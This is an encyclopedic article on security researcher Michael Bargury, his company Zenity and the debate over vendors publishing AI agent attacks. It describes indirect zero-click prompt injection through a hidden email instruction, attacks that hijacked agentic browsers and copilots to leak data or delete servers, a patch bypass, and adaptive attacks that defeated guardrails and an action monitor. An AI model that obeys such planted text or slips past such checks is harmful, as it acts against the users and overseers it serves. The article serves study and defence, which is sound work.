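# Michael Bargury, Zenity and the dispute over AI security research by companies that sell the defence

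## Who Michael Bargury is and how Zenity moved from low-code software to AI agents

Michael Bargury is a security researcher and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, a company that sells protection for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools and data to carry out tasks for a person or company, such as searching files, answering mail or updating customer records. Bargury is known for publicly demonstrating attacks on such systems. In 2024, at the security conference Black Hat, he showed how an outsider could take control of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, without first breaking into anyone's account. Zenity (2024) cited the talk in a press release announcing $38 million of new investment.

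Zenity, Bargury's employer, makes its money from customers who worry about the attacks he demonstrates. This arrangement is common in computer security, and it raises an old question about how much weight readers should give to findings about a danger when the publisher also sells the remedy. The findings may be accurate and important, and the company may also have picked, timed or worded them to bring in customers.

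### Bargury's career

Bargury previously headed security product efforts at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, according to *Michael Bargury*, a speaker biography from the security training organisation SANS. His work covered internet-connected devices, the interfaces programs use to exchange data, and the configuration files engineers use to set up servers automatically. Ben Kliger, now Zenity's chief executive, worked with him at Microsoft on Azure and cloud security, according to VentureBeat. Both men also served in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Huge exit*. They founded Zenity in 2021.

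Outside Zenity, Bargury leads the low-code security project at OWASP, according to SANS. OWASP is a non-profit organisation whose ranked lists of software risks many security teams use as a checklist. He has also written about low-code security for the trade publication Dark Reading and spoken regularly at conferences.

The company's research group, Zenity Labs, has since taken on similar work for AI. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group employs over 30 people to study threats and shares the leadership of OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most serious risks in software built around agents. *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the group contributed the first agent attack techniques to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and credits the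 lab rather than Bargury personally. These contributions expose the work to competitors and independent specialists, which is a point in its favour, but they also give a vendor some say in which risks its future customers will check for.

### An assistant reads a poisoned email

Suppose a company gives its employees an AI assistant that sorts incoming mail, looks things up in the company's files and sends routine replies. An attacker posing as a supplier emails a question about an invoice. Below the signature, in white letters on a white background, the attacker adds an instruction to find the latest password list in the shared folders and send it to a certain address. The employee doesn't see the instruction, but the assistant processes it with the rest of the message. The language model inside the assistant receives the company's instructions and the attacker's as one run of text, and has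 no reliable way to distinguish which has authority. If the model treats the attacker's text as an order, the assistant opens the folder and emails the list.

A prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. This one is indirect, because the attacker never uses the assistant and only plants the text in something the assistant will read. It is also a zero-click attack, because the assistant sorts mail by itself and the employee doesn't have to click or approve anything.

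F5, the American company that has agreed to buy Zenity, uses nearly the same example in its sales argument, with a calendar invitation instead of the email. Otto quotes F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, on why such an attack is hard to catch: "every step was permitted, but the intent was not followed." The assistant in the example was allowed to read mail, open folders and send replies. No one stole a password, and a conventional alarm that watches for forbidden actions would not have gone off.

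A company can defend itself at two moments. While the assistant is running, the company can use a guardrail, a filter that tries to detect and block harmful inputs or outputs. The filter might flag the white sentence before the assistant reads it, or stop the outgoing reply because it contains passwords. The filter is usually an AI model too, and its judgements can be wrong, so an attacker can keep rewording the sentence until one version gets through.

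The company can also look for risks before anything goes wrong, by finding every agent or application in the organisation and checking its permissions and settings. This is called posture management. A reviewer would ask, for example, why a mail-sorting assistant can open the password list. Removing that permission would not stop the injection, but the attacker would get much less from it.

### From office-built apps to agents

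Zenity began with posture management for low-code platforms, which let office staff build applications and automations with little or no programming. It dates the launch of its product to April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. CTech's *Zenity comes out of stealth with $5 million Seed round* named Salesforce and Microsoft's Power Platform as examples of low-code platforms. Somebody in human resources can use such a tool to build a form that writes to a staff database, and the security department may never learn that the form exists or who can open it. According to Zenity (2023), Kliger and Bargury had seen companies struggle to govern such applications while the two were at Microsoft.

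The company kept to that business for longer than its present marketing suggests. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, it still called itself "the world's first platform for securing low-code/no-code development". It began moving into AI that November, when it announced support for enterprise copilots, the AI assistants that software makers were adding to their office products. It says it was the first company to do so. Support for Microsoft 365 Copilot followed in May 2024.

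Zenity's funding announcement of October 2024 used the word "agentic" in its headline and called the company the leader in securing agentic AI. The standard company description at the end of the release still read "agent-less application security platform for enterprise Copilots and Low-Code development". "Agent-less" had its older security meaning there: customers did not need to install a program on every machine. A year later Zenity was calling its product the first security and governance platform "purpose-built for AI agents", and Zenity (2026) repeated the phrase. That claim is hard to reconcile with the company's history, because Zenity put its low-code product on general sale in January 2022 and did not design it for AI agents, although it has added to it since.

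Zenity's move to AI agents was a smaller change than its new slogan makes it look. Office staff build many agents on the same low-code platforms that Zenity was already scanning, and security teams start with the same questions about an agent as they did about a home-made form: who built it, what does it connect to, and who can use it? Zenity had a head start because it had spent four years answering those questions.

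The overlap also made relabelling easy. In its October 2024 announcement, Zenity reported that the average large enterprise had nearly 80,000 "AI agents, apps, and automations" built with low-code tools, and that over 62% of them contained a security vulnerability. That total includes automations that just copy a form into a spreadsheet, so the figures don't show how many agents those companies were running or how many of the agents were vulnerable, though Zenity published them under a headline about agentic AI.

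Some of the work was new, however. An ordinary low-code application follows steps set by its builder, so checking its settings reveals most of what it will do. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, partly based on what it has just read, so checking its settings can't show what an email containing malicious instructions might later lead it to do. Zenity therefore had to monitor agents while they were working. Kliger presents this as the company's main selling point in Gordon (2026), *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round*. Gordon explains that most AI security products screen what users ask of a model or audit what it produces, whereas Zenity says it follows an agent's actions in real time and intervenes when they drift from the agent's original purpose.

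### What the product does

*F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the fullest account of the current product. For discovery, the software maps the agents in a company's network and logs how each one is configured, which tools it can use and what data it processes. For posture management, it then flags agents that run on insecure infrastructure or have wider permissions than they need, such as one that can change a database it only has to read.

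An administrator describes in ordinary language the behaviour to block, and a built-in AI assistant turns the description into guardrails. While an agent runs, the software checks every action it takes against the customer's rules. If an action breaks a rule, the software blocks the action or shuts the agent down, depending on how serious the breach is. It also logs the steps that led to the breach and the application and user session that started the agent. According to The Jerusalem Post, the software can also modify an action before letting it proceed.

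In the email example, Zenity could report beforehand that the assistant has access to the password list, or recognise the outgoing message as one a mail-sorting assistant should not be sending. How far it can intervene depends partly on the assistant's maker, because Zenity's controls work through connections to other companies' platforms and, as Otto notes, can do only what each platform allows.

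### Investors and the sale to F5

Zenity raised money as it moved from low-code software to AI agents, and most of it came after the company had started talking about agents. The table draws on Zenity's timeline and funding announcements.

| Date | Investment | Lead investors | What Zenity offered to secure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | $5 million (seed) | Vertex Ventures, UpWest | Low-code software |
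| September 2023 | $16.5 million (Series A) | Intel Capital | Low-code software |
| July 2024 | Strategic investment | M12 | Copilots and low-code software |
| October 2024 | $38 million (Series B) | Third Point Ventures, DTCP | "Agentic AI", copilots and low-code software |
| August 2026 | $125 million (Series C) | Norwest | AI agents |

The July 2024 investment is the odd one because it came from M12, Microsoft's venture capital arm. It made Microsoft a part-owner of Zenity, the company for which Bargury carries out his attacks, the most famous of which were on Microsoft products. The sum was probably modest, since the four numbered rounds add up to $184.5 million and CTech's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C* puts the company's total funding at about $185 million. Zenity disclosed an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot the following month, which is decent evidence that the investment did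 not buy its silence. The disclosure has no bearing on the other worry, that Zenity gains from making such products look dangerous.

On 3 December 2026 F5, which sells network management software and security tools, agreed to buy all of Zenity's shares. InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026), which summarises F5's filing with the American securities regulator, reports that F5 will pay about $700 million, using its own cash and a loan of up to $500 million. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) instead reports a price of $900 million, with $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock.

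Most of the gap probably comes from what each figure includes. F5's $700 million leaves out additional equity that it will grant to keep Zenity's employees, a point that EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) and Faisal both make. The Israeli news site News1, in *חברת F5 רוכשת את זניטי הישראלית במזומן ובמניות במעל 900 מיליון דולר* (2026), counts cash, shares and retention grants together and arrives at more than $900 million. (The Jerusalem Post instead adds the retention equity on top of $900 million and gets close to $1 billion.)

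That still leaves a $50 million difference between the two cash figures. F5's price is "cash-free, debt-free", meaning it values the business as if it had no cash or debt. A buyer on such terms normally pays extra for any cash the company holds, and Zenity had raised $125 million four months earlier. This could explain the difference, though this explanation doesn't appear in any of the reports.

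The deal had not closed as of early December. F5 needs regulatory approval and expects to complete the purchase by April 2027. It expects only about $20 million of revenue from Zenity in its current fiscal year, though that presumably covers just the months after closing. Even so, F5 is paying mainly for future demand, because it expects companies to use many more agents and to want to pay someone to control them.

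Bargury has a large personal stake in that view. Globes reports that he and Kliger each hold 10% of Zenity and will each receive about $100 million in cash, plus tens of millions of dollars in shares. *אקזיט סייבר* (גלעד, 2026), in the newspaper's Hebrew edition, puts the total at about $100 million each, including shares. The Hebrew figure fits a 10% stake better, since a tenth of $750 million is $75 million and a tenth of $900 million is $90 million. Either way, Bargury, whose best-known work shows that AI agents are unsafe, stands to make something like $100 million because a buyer believes companies will pay to make them safer.

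## How Zenity's research also sells its product, and Bargury's case for publishing it

Zenity gives its larger research projects brand names and presents them at Black Hat, held in Las Vegas every August. AgentFlayer (2025) was a collection of attacks on AI agents used in offices, and PleaseFix (2026) was about web browsers with built-in agents. Bargury presented both with colleagues, and Zenity used both to promote its product. He had already explained in April 2025 why he thinks researchers should publish such attacks, and his argument is more careful than the later press releases.

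### AgentFlayer

The researchers attacked six products, and Zenity (2025) listed the results in a press release of 6 August. They gained access to a ChatGPT user's Google Drive and compromised the user's later sessions by planting false memories. Memories are notes that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next. A customer support agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, leaked entire customer databases. Microsoft had demonstrated that agent on stage. Salesforce's Einstein sent customer correspondence to addresses the researchers controlled. Cursor, an AI program for writing code, leaked developers' credentials when connected to the task-tracking tool Jira. The researchers also made Google's Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot deceive their users and leak private conversations.

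Before going public, Zenity notified the companies whose products it had attacked. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. OpenAI issued a patch, and Microsoft patched Copilot Studio. "Multiple vendors" declined to issue fixes, saying their products were working as intended. Zenity didn't name them, so a company using one of the other four products couldn't tell from the release whether its supplier had fixed anything.

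Some of Zenity's wording goes further than its findings. In the release, Zenity described the whole set as zero-click attacks. *AgentFlayer* (2025), its landing page for the research, claims this only for "several scenarios", and the Gemini attack described there starts once somebody is using the assistant. Zenity also reported finding over 3,000 Copilot Studio agents on the open internet that would reveal which internal tools they had. That makes them promising targets, but it doesn't mean Zenity got customer data out of them. Kliger, the chief executive, said attackers were "already exploiting these systems in production" without giving an example.

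Kliger's next sentence was "This is why Zenity has built the industry's first agent-centric security platform". In the rest of the release, Zenity invited readers to see the attacks live at its booth and to reserve a place at its October summit. The landing page ended with a button for booking a product demonstration.

Zenity's research helps sell its product, and the sales and investment pay for more research. When the company announced its $125 million round in August 2026, a year after AgentFlayer, it listed the project as evidence of its leadership, along with Zenity's later attacks and its work on standards. It also said it would spend some of the money on expanding Zenity Labs.

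### PleaseFix

An agentic browser reads pages, fills in forms and clicks for the user, in accounts where they are already logged in. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading what the user has open on another. An agent can get around that policy without exploiting a software bug, because it can read an instruction on one site and act on it in another. Zenity calls the underlying confusion Intent Collision. The weakness is the same as in the poisoned email example, but here the agent can act across the user's whole browser.

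Zenity (2026) published the first PleaseFix attacks in March, mainly against Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. On 5 August Bargury and his colleague Stav Cohen extended them to four more products. The table combines accounts from Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026), SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* and the Russian news site SecurityLab's *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (2026).

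| Product | What the researchers achieved | What the platform maker did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | Copied a user's email, shared the whole Google Drive with an attacker, took over Slack, X and Claude accounts | Classified the reports as "informative" |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | Sent phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts, placed an Amazon order for delivery to the attacker | Acknowledged the report and later strengthened its protections |
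| Comet (Perplexity) | Took over a password vault and locked the user out, gained remote control of the computer | Blocked access to local files, a fix that Zenity bypassed twice |
| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | Deleted live servers in a cloud account | No individual response reported |
| Copilot in Edge (Microsoft) | Corrupted an entire database | No individual response reported |

Bug-reporting programmes usually label a report "informative" when it is useful but doesn't call for a fix. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that the five companies responded much as they had to AgentFlayer, with some issuing fixes and others calling the behaviour intended. In *The Summer of Johann*, Simon Willison reviewed a series of reports by another researcher, Johann Rehberger, and found that platform makers had also left an "alarming number" of those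 problems unfixed.

SecurityWeek reported that the Atlas findings remained unpatched, while SecurityLab reported that OpenAI had confirmed strengthening Atlas and extending the same measures to the browser functions of its ChatGPT app. Both reports can be true, because better filtering makes an attack less likely to work without removing the weakness it exploits. OpenAI was due to stop supporting Atlas on 9 August, four days after the talk, so the attacks would not stay relevant for long in their original form.

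According to SecurityLab, Bargury credited OpenAI's Atlas with the most protective barriers of all the browsers his team tested and said the others were even more vulnerable. In *PleaseFix*, the abstract for another talk on the same research, Bargury (2026) promised to explain which defences had made his team's work difficult. Buyers can use that kind of comparison, and someone who only wanted to alarm them would have had little reason to offer it.

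Zenity announced the new funding on Monday 3 August and presented PleaseFix two days later. It had reported the attacks to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026 and to OpenAI in January, so both had about seven months' notice. Many security companies announce news at Black Hat, and CTech's article on PleaseFix ends by reporting that another company, Sweet Security, announced new AI protections there. It isn't clear from the dates alone whether Zenity arranged the funding news around the research or used the week when its customers were in town.

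In its recap of the conference, Zenity (2026) described PleaseFix, the funding round and the launch of a free service as "one argument told three ways". The argument was that agents need security designed for how they behave. Zenity ended the recap by inviting readers to sign up for a demonstration.

Some coverage presented the demonstrations as actual harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The monitor's AI-generated summary, OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), describes the flaws as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". The researchers were showing what an attacker could do, and none of the news reports on PleaseFix identifies a harmed user. Zenity didn't write the OECD entry, but anyone who counts such entries to measure real damage will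 count a conference talk as an attack that harmed users.

Security companies can publish this kind of work with less showmanship. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the consultancy Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes similar design flaws, with working attacks and advice for developers. It doesn't name the products, because their makers had declined coordinated disclosure and Trail of Bits considered the flaws common to agentic browsers in general. Despite its plainer style, Trail of Bits also has a commercial interest, since it sells security services. Zenity's list of product names is also more useful to somebody choosing a browser.

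### Bargury's argument for publishing attacks

Bargury made his case in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, which he wrote on his personal site, mbgsec, on 29 April 2025, before AgentFlayer and PleaseFix. He argued against the assumption that a responsible researcher who gets a prompt injection to work should report it privately and keep quiet.

Private reporting makes sense for an ordinary software flaw. The maker fixes the code, customers install the fix, and the attack stops working, so a few weeks of secrecy protects people. Bargury argues that prompt injection "can't be fixed" in this way. If a platform maker blocks one successful prompt, somebody will find another, often on the same day. Telling customers the problem is fixed then harms them, because they stop worrying about an agent that attackers can still control.

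Bargury sees the danger as the result of a tradeoff. An agent that can do more for its user can also do more for whoever hijacks it, and each platform maker decides how much risk to accept for more power. Customers have to live with that decision, so he thinks they should know what it is. He thinks they can't judge it from abstract warnings and need "visceral examples of what could go wrong". He adds that platform makers won't hold back powerful features for safety unless the public is watching.

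OpenAI has since conceded much of Zenity's premise. Fortune (2025) quoted the company in December as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI sells agents, so it had no obvious commercial reason to agree, although a company can benefit from lowering expectations about its own product. Daniel Miessler, in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, recalls asking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about it in person, and says Altman thought a solution would take a fundamental advance in computer science.

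People who accept the premise can still reject Bargury's conclusion. In another essay, *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, Miessler quotes an opponent who also thinks these attacks have no security fix, and who concludes that publishing successful prompts makes things "considerably worse". On this view, publication mostly helps attackers if no fix is coming. Miessler answers that defenders can take partial measures, and that they choose them better when they know how real attacks work.

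The disagreement is mainly about what defenders can do with a published attack. AgentFlayer suggests that if a company learns a support agent can leak its whole customer database, it can cut the agent's access that afternoon without waiting for Microsoft. To do this, the company needs to know only what the attack achieved and which permissions made it possible, not the exact text that worked. Bargury's argument therefore supports vivid public demonstrations better than it supports publishing every successful prompt.

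His comparison with malware has the same weakness. He proposes that defenders treat prompt injections like malware, which security companies share quickly and openly, "or rather" its hashes, as he puts it, instead of reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which antivirus software can use to recognise the file but nobody can use to run the malware. Hashes are less useful for prompts, because changing one word produces a new hash and often leaves the attack working. To share something more helpful, defenders would have to circulate descriptions of the attack or the prompt itself, which others could then use to attack.

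The comparison with malware also describes a good market for Zenity. If prompt injection were an ordinary flaw, platform makers would eventually fix it at their own expense and customers would need less outside protection. Malware never went away, and companies have paid for protection against it for decades. Bargury doesn't make this point, and it doesn't count against his premise, which OpenAI shares. But it is a reason to look for support from people who don't sell agent security before accepting his view of who should provide the remedy.

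### "AI hijacking"

The day before the disclosure post, Bargury published *AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection* (2025), in which he argued that the usual name for the problem, Willison's term "prompt injection", misleads people. It recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form and a badly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack with standard libraries that keep the user's text separate from the program's commands. Bargury thinks the similar name leads security teams to expect a similar fix for AI, and to picture a well-behaved system corrupted by hostile text from outside.

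He thinks the system was never well behaved in that sense. He writes that AI "inherently does not follow instructions", and that it will pursue its user's goals, an attacker's or its own "all the same". Taken literally, this is too strong, since nobody would buy an assistant that ignored its instructions most of the time. The claim is easier to defend if he means that a user can't count on the AI to obey when its input includes hostile text.

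Bargury proposed the term "AI hijacking", or "AIjacking", because it names the outcome defenders want to prevent without specifying the attacker's method. At Black Hat in 2024 he had tried "remote Copilot execution", modelled on "remote code execution", the security term for running your own code on someone else's machine. He dropped it partly because "copilot" had gone out of fashion. The American standards agency NIST also uses the term "agent hijacking", but for one type of indirect prompt injection, and Bargury wanted a term for the larger problem.

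The term "AI hijacking" suits Zenity's pitch, although it isn't a Zenity brand and competitors can use it freely. Compared with "prompt injection", it shifts attention from the incoming text, which many rival products filter, to what the agent does next, which Zenity sells software to monitor.

### Free tools and shared standards

Zenity also gives some of its work away, which is the best argument that its research is more than advertising. Zenity Labs has published source code, tools and slides from Bargury's 2024 Black Hat talks. It also publishes TTPs.ai, a guide to attack techniques that security teams can rehearse against their own agents. In December 2025 Zenity released Safe Harbor, an open-source tool that gives an agent a harmless action to take when it detects something wrong, so that it can drop a suspicious task instead of completing it (Zenity, 2025). Rivals can inspect and reuse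 this material, and attackers can do the same with at least the attack code.

AI Total, the free service launched at Black Hat in 2026, applies the malware comparison. It tests "skills", packages of instructions that people download to give an agent a new ability. The service runs each skill in a sealed environment containing bait, such as fake credentials, and records what the skill does. The name seems to refer to VirusTotal, the shared malware-checking service that Bargury had praised in his disclosure post.

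Zenity launched the service along with a finding about real criminals, who had copied legitimate skills, waited for the copies to build up a good reputation, and then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. The affected family of skills had well over a million installations, though Zenity didn't say how many users lost anything. Vercel, which runs the registry where the skills appeared, and GitHub, which hosts code, removed them within hours of hearing about them. The removals helped people who will never buy anything from Zenity. The service is free but not independent, since Zenity runs it and can change the terms.

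Bargury also works on standards that competitors can use. He is a core contributor to MITRE ATLAS and co-leads OWASP's AIVSS, a scheme for scoring how serious an AI vulnerability is. The AIVSS role is slightly awkward for him because he argues that the most common attack on AI agents usually isn't a vulnerability.

### Does he think these are vulnerabilities?

In April 2025 Bargury wrote that prompt injections "are not vulnerabilities to be patched. They're demonstrations." Just over three months later Zenity put "Vulnerabilities" in the headline of its AgentFlayer release and reported which companies had issued patches. It also treated some platform makers' refusal to issue patches as a sign of "a critical gap" in the industry's approach. Those companies had called the behaviour intended, which is close to Bargury's own description of the problem as "a design choice". They can close a report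 by calling the behaviour intended, but Bargury thinks that choice obliges them to tell customers what risk they have chosen.

His 2026 abstract has the same tension. He lists the powers browser makers have given their agents and says "These are design choices, not vulnerabilities", but in the next paragraph he introduces PleaseFix as "a new vulnerability class".

Bargury's disclosure post removes part of the difficulty by making an exception for risks that platform makers take without realising it. Private reporting helps in those cases, he writes, provided the report is about "the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt", meaning how the maker built the agent and what it can reach. Comet's access to files on the user's computer and the purchase through Atlas both fit the exception well, because each involved a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, a limit that engineers meant to enforce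 and didn't. Perplexity could restrict Comet's file access in code and tried to, so Zenity had good reason to report the holes in the restriction. OpenAI had deliberately blocked Atlas's agent from completing orders, and the researchers found a way around the block.

Other attacks fit less well. In the Claude demonstration, the user asked for a summary of recent emails and the agent obeyed a hidden instruction in one of them. Anthropic could narrow what the agent may do next, but people install it to read mail and act in logged-in accounts. The AgentFlayer patches are also hard to classify, since Zenity didn't say in the release whether OpenAI and Microsoft had changed what their agents could reach or had only blocked the prompts that worked. If they only blocked prompts, the patches were the kind of fix Bargury had warned would give customers false comfort. Zenity did caution readers in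 the same release against relying solely on the makers' protections.

People with no stake in Zenity also disagree about whether to call prompt injection a vulnerability. Joseph Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, agrees with Bargury that the application's architecture is usually what needs fixing. But he describes a case where no redesign would help. An AI system reads security logs and raises alarms, and an attacker plants text in the logs that makes it ignore a break-in. Thacker would call that injection a vulnerability in its own right. Miessler, replying to him, wants defenders to treat prompt injection in general as an active vulnerability, even while there is no fix for it.

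So Zenity's use of "vulnerability" is defensible, but Bargury uses the word differently. His exception covers the private reports and many of the fixes that followed, but not using the word in a headline for every successful attack, because customers would take it to mean that the platform makers had left a fixable flaw unrepaired. By Bargury's account, many of these attacks exploit risks that customers accepted when they gave an agent that much access.

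## What critics say about commercial AI security research, and how Bargury's views bear on it

Several people who work in security have criticised how their industry sells protection for AI. They write about the market as a whole and don't name Zenity or Bargury. A brief web search found nobody who criticises either by name, and no direct reply from Bargury to these critics. Much of his writing on the subject predates their essays, so it can show where he agrees with them but not how he would answer them.

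### Attacks that always succeed

The harshest of these essays is *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, by Sander Schulhoff, who runs HackAPrompt, a competition in which people try to trick language models. Schulhoff describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is partly speculative. The head of security at a large company hears that prompt injection is a problem and calls a vendor. The vendor runs an automated red-teaming tool, which uses one language model to write and refine attacks on another, and soon gets the company's AI to do something alarming. The vendor then offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost every attack.

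Schulhoff objects to both halves of the pitch, the attack tool and the guardrail. He says every current model can be tricked, so the tool will succeed against any customer, and a particular customer learns very little from its success. He says the guardrail can be tricked too. A model like GPT-5 has about one followed by a million zeroes possible prompts, he argues, so a filter that stops 99% of them still lets through more than anyone could count. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and the filter's value depends on how easily an attacker can find one that works.

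Schulhoff helped to test this in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). He and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, attacked 12 published defences. People who build such defences usually test them against a fixed list of old attacks. This team adapted its attacks to each defence by trying a prompt, scoring the result, keeping what worked best and revising it. A model trained by trial and error revised the prompts for some defences, and a search program revised them for others. The team also ran an online competition in which over 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

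Most of the 12 defences had originally been reported to let almost no attacks through, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Stock attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

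These results apply to a determined attacker with a lot of feedback. When the search program attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which somebody emailing a stranger's assistant would not get. The team tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure how hard it was. They also concluded that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, a milder view than Schulhoff's own verdict that guardrails "don't work".

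None of the 12 was a Zenity product. The most similar was MELON, which looks at an agent's actions and not only its incoming text. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same action. The search attack got past MELON 76% of the time without being designed around it, and 95% of the time once the attackers knew how it worked. So watching actions alone doesn't solve the problem for a vendor that still has to infer from them whether something is wrong.

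Schulhoff considers most research into new attacks "almost entirely useless", because everyone already knows the models can be broken. He makes an exception for companies testing the systems they use, and advises them to concentrate on where the model connects to other software, because permissions go wrong there. His example of a real danger is a mail assistant that forwards a user's inbox to an attacker. Bargury's best-known demonstrations are of this kind. Given Schulhoff's view of models, it is unsurprising that Bargury's team could hijack five browsers. Their more useful finding is what a hijacked browser could reach, such as a password vault in Comet's case, because a platform maker or customer can change that access.

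Zenity's marketing sometimes closely matches the pattern Schulhoff describes, though. When Zenity launched protection for agents built with OpenAI's AgentKit toolkit, it said the product followed its own research into "critical gaps" in AgentKit's guardrails and closed those gaps.

Much of Zenity's business also falls outside Schulhoff's criticism. He calls observability, compliance and governance "very important and useful", and these include Zenity's posture management and logging. He sees some use for very narrow guardrails as well, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors. His main advice is to hire an AI security expert or retrain the existing team, and he sells a course, private testing and consulting. He therefore has as much reason to play down guardrails as Zenity has to emphasise attacks, although this doesn't change the numbers in the paper.

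### Hard and soft boundaries

Bargury made part of the critics' argument before they did. In July 2025 he published *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, which Zenity Labs republished. He complained that guardrails had become the leading idea in AI security while attackers were "having a ball". He quoted the security tester Jason Haddix describing a client that paid an exorbitant sum for guardrails that testers got past in 20 minutes.

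Bargury calls guardrails soft boundaries because they depend on a model's training or judgement, as do a platform maker's instructions to its model about what to refuse. Soft boundaries are easy to add and work most of the time. He shows ChatGPT, for example, refusing to store a false memory planted in a document. But, he says, "Hackers don't care about what happens most of the time." He argues that some input will always get through, and that when it does, the model is working as designed.

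A hard boundary is a limit that ordinary software enforces, so it fails only through a software bug. For the mail-sorting assistant, an instruction never to send passwords to strangers would be a soft boundary. A program that gave the assistant no way to send mail would set a hard one, which no wording in the attacker's email could change.

Bargury gives three examples from real products:

- Salesforce's Einstein displayed customer records in a fixed layout without passing them back to the language model, so instructions hidden in a record would never reach the model.
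- Microsoft Copilot did not display images from web addresses. Attackers like such images because they can put stolen data into the address, and the user's browser then sends it to them when it loads the picture.
- ChatGPT did display images, but first checked that the user had supplied the address and that the model had not made it up.

Bargury added "Until someone finds a bypass" to each of his examples of a hard boundary. Three weeks later, his team gave a talk presenting one attack that extracted keys from ChatGPT through an invisible image and another that hijacked Einstein through a customer case. He had advertised the talk in the essay, so he probably already knew that two of his three examples could be bypassed. The attacks don't refute his distinction, since he had said that hard boundaries fail through bugs, but a buyer can't take "hard", which describes how a limit is enforced,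 to mean unbreakable.

Perplexity's repair of its Comet browser shows this difference. Schulhoff had cited an earlier series of failed patches to Comet as evidence that a platform maker can't fix such problems without removing much of what the browser does. He argues that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". After Zenity reported that a calendar invitation could make Comet steal files from the user's computer, Perplexity blocked the agent from opening local file addresses. Zenity says its researchers got round the block by putting "view-source:" in front of the address, and that Perplexity closed that hole the same day. The fixes didn't make Comet's model any harder to trick, but they removed the access to local files that this attack needed.

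It had also lost a feature, which Bargury sees as the main trouble with hard boundaries. They "nerf the agent", he writes, by removing useful abilities along with dangerous ones. Microsoft could have denied web access to the agent that searches a company's files, but then Copilot could not have used what it found to look something up online. Platform makers want people to use their agents, so they have been removing the limits. Anthropic had been reluctant to let Claude browse the web, for instance, and OpenAI had kept its browsing agent on a separate experimental page, but both companies had dropped these restrictions by July 2025.

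Bargury then announces that the solution is simple and stops mid-sentence, apparently as a joke. His later comments give part of the answer. In November 2025, in his running notes on mbgsec (2026), he greeted a new design rule from Meta with "Hard boundaries becoming popular!" Under the rule, an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. He immediately saw a difficulty, which is that an inbox contains both the user's private mail and the attacker's, and the software can't easily tell them apart.

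Schulhoff's preferred defence, a research design called CaMeL, also belongs on the hard side. As he explains it, the system sets an agent's permissions from the user's request before the agent reads anything, so an agent asked to summarise mail cannot send it. He argued that this fails when a task needs both reading and sending. In February 2026 he added a correction saying that he had misdescribed CaMeL and that his attack would not work on it. He and Bargury agree more than the titles of their essays suggest, since both would rather restrict what an agent can do than instruct it to be careful.

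### "Hard boundaries" as a sales phrase

Four months after the essay, Zenity was selling hard boundaries through a new product that checks the actions of agents built in Microsoft Foundry. Enterprise Security Tech's *Zenity Plugs the Security Gap in Microsoft's Booming Agentic AI Ecosystem* quotes Bargury saying that the work with Microsoft would let companies "implement hard boundaries when adopting AI agents at scale". Zenity used the phrase "hard boundaries" again when it announced its $125 million funding round. According to Enterprise DNA, it introduced a product called Runtime Boundaries in July 2026.

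The distinction didn't originate with Zenity. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at Black Hat in 2025, Brauchler said that guardrails offer no hard guarantees and that every one "can and will be bypassed". Zenity's own blog post on the Comet repair credits the distinction to another writer, Idan Habler, and doesn't mention Bargury. The idea is easier to trust because people without Zenity's interests reached it too.

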